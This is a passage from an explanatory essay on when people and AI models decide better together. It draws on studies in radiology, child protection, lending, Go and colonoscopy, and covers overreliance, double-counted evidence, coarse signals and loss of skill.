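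The researchers checked seven studies of doctors reading scans, heart traces and videos, five of which used a simulated AI. In three studies, doctors working with the AI did better than either alone, and in all three the doctors alone were slightly or clearly better than the AI. In the other four, the AI alone was better than the doctors, and the doctors did more harm than good when they overruled it. For example, radiologists reading knee scans correctly kept their own answer against the AI 202 times and wrongly did so 238 times. They scored 77% with the AI, compared with 76% without it and 80% for the AI alone.

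A better AI can widen the gap between the person's score and its own. Suppose a new version also gets right 50 of the 100 cases that only the person had got right, which raises its score to 850. If she switches at the same rates as before, her score rises from 780 to 800, but she is now 50 cases behind the AI instead of 20. This is because she has fewer of its errors to catch and makes as many wrong overrides as before.

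### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also mistake an AI's estimate for new evidence. Suppose that disease and no disease are equally likely before a scan. A radiologist reads the scan and puts the chance of disease at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and an AI that reads the same scan gives the same estimate. If the two estimates came from separate evidence, she could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, a chance of 94%. But if both come from the same shadow on the image, the AI's estimate adds nothing, and the chance is still 80%.

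Real cases usually lie somewhere between these extremes. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models them by treating evidence as a collection of equally informative clues. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and trust is how much weight the person gives the AI's opinion.

For example, suppose a person with 12 clues is right 84.1% of the time alone, and an AI with only four clues is right about 72% of the time. She adds the AI's opinion to her own without allowing for any overlap. Under the model, her accuracy is then:

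| The AI's four clues | If she gives the AI full weight | If she gives it half weight |
|---|---|---|
| She already had all of them | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| All of them are new to her | 87.6% | 86.9% |

When the AI uses clues she already has, its advice makes her decisions worse, because four of her 12 clues now count double. Distrusting the AI limits this damage, but it also reduces the benefit when the AI's clues are new to her. The best level of trust therefore depends on which clues the AI uses as well as on how accurate it is.

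Overlap also narrows the range in which the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. If the person shares half of the AI's clues and gives it full weight, they can do better together as long as the AI has less than about 1.6 times as much information as she has. If she shares 90% of its clues, the AI must have between 0.8 and 1.07 times as much. Below that range, she does worse with the AI than alone, and above it, the AI would do better without her.

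Kong and colleagues applied the model to 315 online workers who answered exam questions before and after seeing an AI's response. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The estimated overlap was small, between 7% and 13%, so double-counting did little harm. The bigger mistake was trusting the AI too little, as the workers gave it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Workers paired with GPT-4o were right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone. Those paired with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b did about as well as Llama alone.

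The researchers then simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's whenever they differed, using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 with Llama. The workers had read Llama's reasoning, which the rule ignored, and apparently noticed some of Llama's mistakes.

Double-counting should matter more in radiology, where the person and the AI look at the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The combined opinion of five experienced specialists served as the right answer.

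The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI assigned them high confidence and reduced it when the AI assigned them low confidence. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own assessments. If they had made only the first mistake, the predictions could still have helped, though less than they should. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, either a radiologist alone or the AI alone should decide most cases. The experiment used an AI from 2019, and a more accurate one would probably shift more cases to the AI.

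### Knowledge that only the person has

The clinical history, which the AI hadn't seen, did make the radiologists more accurate. The usual argument for keeping a person involved is that they may have information the AI lacks, and a trial in child protection provides the best evidence that this can work.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to discuss reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The teams have minutes to decide which families to investigate, and they choose about 30%. The researchers randomly divided 4,681 children into two groups. For one group, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. For the other group, the teams made their decisions without the score, as usual.

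The program calculated the score mostly from the family's past contact with child protection services. It didn't use the current allegation, which the workers had just heard read aloud. The workers could look up almost all of the family history themselves, but the score saved them from piecing it together in a few minutes.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on a broader index of hospital visits that can indicate maltreatment, a difference that just met that standard.

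The teams got these results by choosing better which children to investigate, not by following the score. They investigated as many families as before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. But the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than the equivalent children in the other group. Their notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills think the score freed the workers to consider what was new in the allegation, but they can't rule out that seeing any score prompted the teams to think harder.

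The trial shows augmentation, but the evidence for complementarity is indirect because the law didn't allow a program to decide by itself. The researchers used generous assumptions to estimate how well the program might have done alone. Workers with the score did better than that estimate, though the difference could be chance. The calculations also suggest that the program alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families without preventing more harm to their children.

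In a second trial, decisions did move towards the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more services and foster care for the children with the highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Reports may also have fallen simply because children in foster care had left home, so hospital records would be a useful check.

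Private knowledge isn't enough, since the radiologists had some too and the AI still didn't help them. One likely reason is that they and the AI were interpreting the same image, whereas the Colorado score left out the allegation, and everyone in the room knew it. Grimon and Mills suggest that withholding some information from a program may make it more useful to the people working with it. Alex Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, similarly argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker AI with independent information can help a team more than the most accurate one. Neither trial compared a narrow program with a broad one, so this is still a hypothesis.

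People don't need private knowledge to improve on the AI's choices either. Players in the wildfire game had none, and they still did slightly better with the shortened list than the AI did alone.

### Simpler signals

If people weigh an AI's opinion badly, showing them less of it may help. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve or refuse loan applications modelled on real ones. Some saw an AI's score for each applicant, some saw only whether the score was above a cut-off, and some saw neither.

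People who saw only whether the score was above 50% made the right decision four percentage points more often than people who saw the full score, and six points more often than people without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those with the full score. Cut-offs of 30% and 70% worked less well. The researchers had predicted that 50% would be best, because it is the point at which someone relying on the AI alone should start approving loans.

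Aitken and colleagues proved that accurate probabilities are at least as useful to farmers as any simpler message, but their proof assumes that people use the probabilities perfectly. The loan specialists didn't, so a message with less information led to better decisions.

But the specialists also had no useful information that the AI lacked. Their best policy was to follow the AI's prediction, and a plain "above 50%" made that easier. Suppose instead that a loan officer has just learned that an applicant lost his job. If the AI gave a 95% chance of repayment before this news, the loan may still be sound. If it gave 55%, the officer should probably refuse. An officer who sees only "above 50%" can't tell these two cases apart. Simple signals are therefore best where the person has little to add, which is also where the case for letting the machine decide is strongest.

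### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common proposal for reducing overreliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. According to the review of earlier work in *AI Watchdog* (2026), such measures reduce overreliance on single decisions more dependably than explanations do. In five earlier studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. Resource rationality would predict this, since checking an answer saves no effort if it is as hard as doing the task.

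These results don't hold in every setting. In an experiment also cited in *AI Watchdog*, 373 people predicted violence by psychiatric patients, and three such measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways of making people reflect on an AI's plans for a writing task and found few reliable differences in overreliance. Asking people to think more about the AI's reasons can even increase overreliance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people making decisions about tutoring relied more on wrong suggestions when the AI supplied written reasoning.

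Reducing overreliance may not improve decisions, either. Suppose the person in the 1,000 cases becomes more attached to her own answers after committing to them. She now switches in 20% of the cases where only she was right, down from 40%, which halves her overreliance. But she switches in only 45% of the cases where only the AI was right, down from 60%. Her score falls from 780 to 770, although a study that measured only overreliance would show an improvement.

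In all seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the doctors gave their own diagnosis first. In four, the doctors still did worse than the AI. Answering first preserves the person's independent opinion, but someone still has to combine it with the AI's.

A formula can combine the answers of people and AI models, so that nobody has to decide how much to trust anybody else. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases with known diagnoses. The researchers combined separate answers from medical professionals and five AI models by calculation. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and AI models made different mistakes. But these groups existed only in a simulation, and a doctor with a real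 patient may not accept being one vote among several.

### Describing outcomes or recommending a choice

None of the main cases tested a description of outcomes against a recommendation for the same decision. A few smaller studies come close.

Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, had 21 people choose investments for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old. One AI assistant recommended funds. The other asked people to write down what they planned to buy and why, then commented on it, for example by pointing out risks they had overlooked. The assistant that commented led to slightly better investments and fitted more easily into people's own thinking, while the one that recommended funds took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas. Participants were about evenly split on which they preferred.

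The study is too small to settle much. Reicherts and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which pilots chose where to divert a flight. One system highlighted problems at nearby airports as the flight went on, while another recommended an airport. Pilots accepted the highlights more readily than the recommendations and relied on them less when they were wrong. They decided faster when they had both.

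So describing outcomes seems to reduce overreliance, but it gives the person more work. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends mainly on who knows the goal. In the wildfire game the goal was fixed, but the designers of a patient decision aid can't know how much a particular patient minds taking a daily tablet.

The analysts' agent recommended technical choices, such as how to measure crop yield, that depended on what the board valued. It could instead have described the programme's effect both per hectare and per dollar, which would have taken little extra computing and let the board decide which measure mattered more.

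Descriptions can steer people too, as the different ways of stating a statin's benefit probably do. The Colorado score could easily have become a recommendation if managers had ordered an investigation of every child who scored above a certain number.

### What happens to people's skill

All these comparisons take people's ability as fixed. If people lose skill because they use an AI, the gain from its help today could turn into a loss later.

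The long-run evidence from the board game Go is encouraging. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The moves, as judged by an AI program, improved after AI overtook the best human players in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopy. Before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of patients. Afterwards, the figure was about 22% for patients examined without it.

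Both results come from comparing one period with another, so other changes, such as in the patients or the workload, may have contributed. If both are real, how people used the AI may explain why they differ. Go players study with a program between games and then must play without it. The colonoscopy AI pointed to growths while the doctor was still looking, so doctors may have got less practice at searching for themselves.

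Like Go training, the planning tutor in the spider game corrected people during practice and then left them to play alone. The Kenyan clinicians with AI Consult also seemed to learn, though nobody tested them without it. Grimon and Mills found no clear sign of learning in either direction, and at the end of their trial supervisors could still explain what the score left out.

The risk of losing skill is probably greatest for beginners, who may never acquire it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a review, lists loss of skill among the central risks, especially for trainees. The review does not measure that loss, and a long trial that followed trainees with and without AI would be more useful.

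A more accurate AI also gives people less reason to check it. Suppose a check takes three minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. If the AI is wrong in one case out of 20, a person finds about one error per hour of checking. If it is wrong in one case out of 200, finding an error takes about ten hours. Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations at the Wharton School, points out in the Wharton Human AI Research article that an employer would have to pay more and more to keep people checking carefully.

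Average scores may hide the loss of skill for a long time. If the person in the 1,000 cases stopped thinking and always took the AI's answer, her score would rise from 780 to 800. The loss would show only when the AI was unavailable or met a kind of case it handled badly.

The same article suggests taking the AI away from time to time to keep people in practice. This would also show whether they were getting worse. It does no harm in Go, because players compete without the program anyway. But in a clinic, if the AI does catch more growths, doctors would miss some of them on the days they worked without it.
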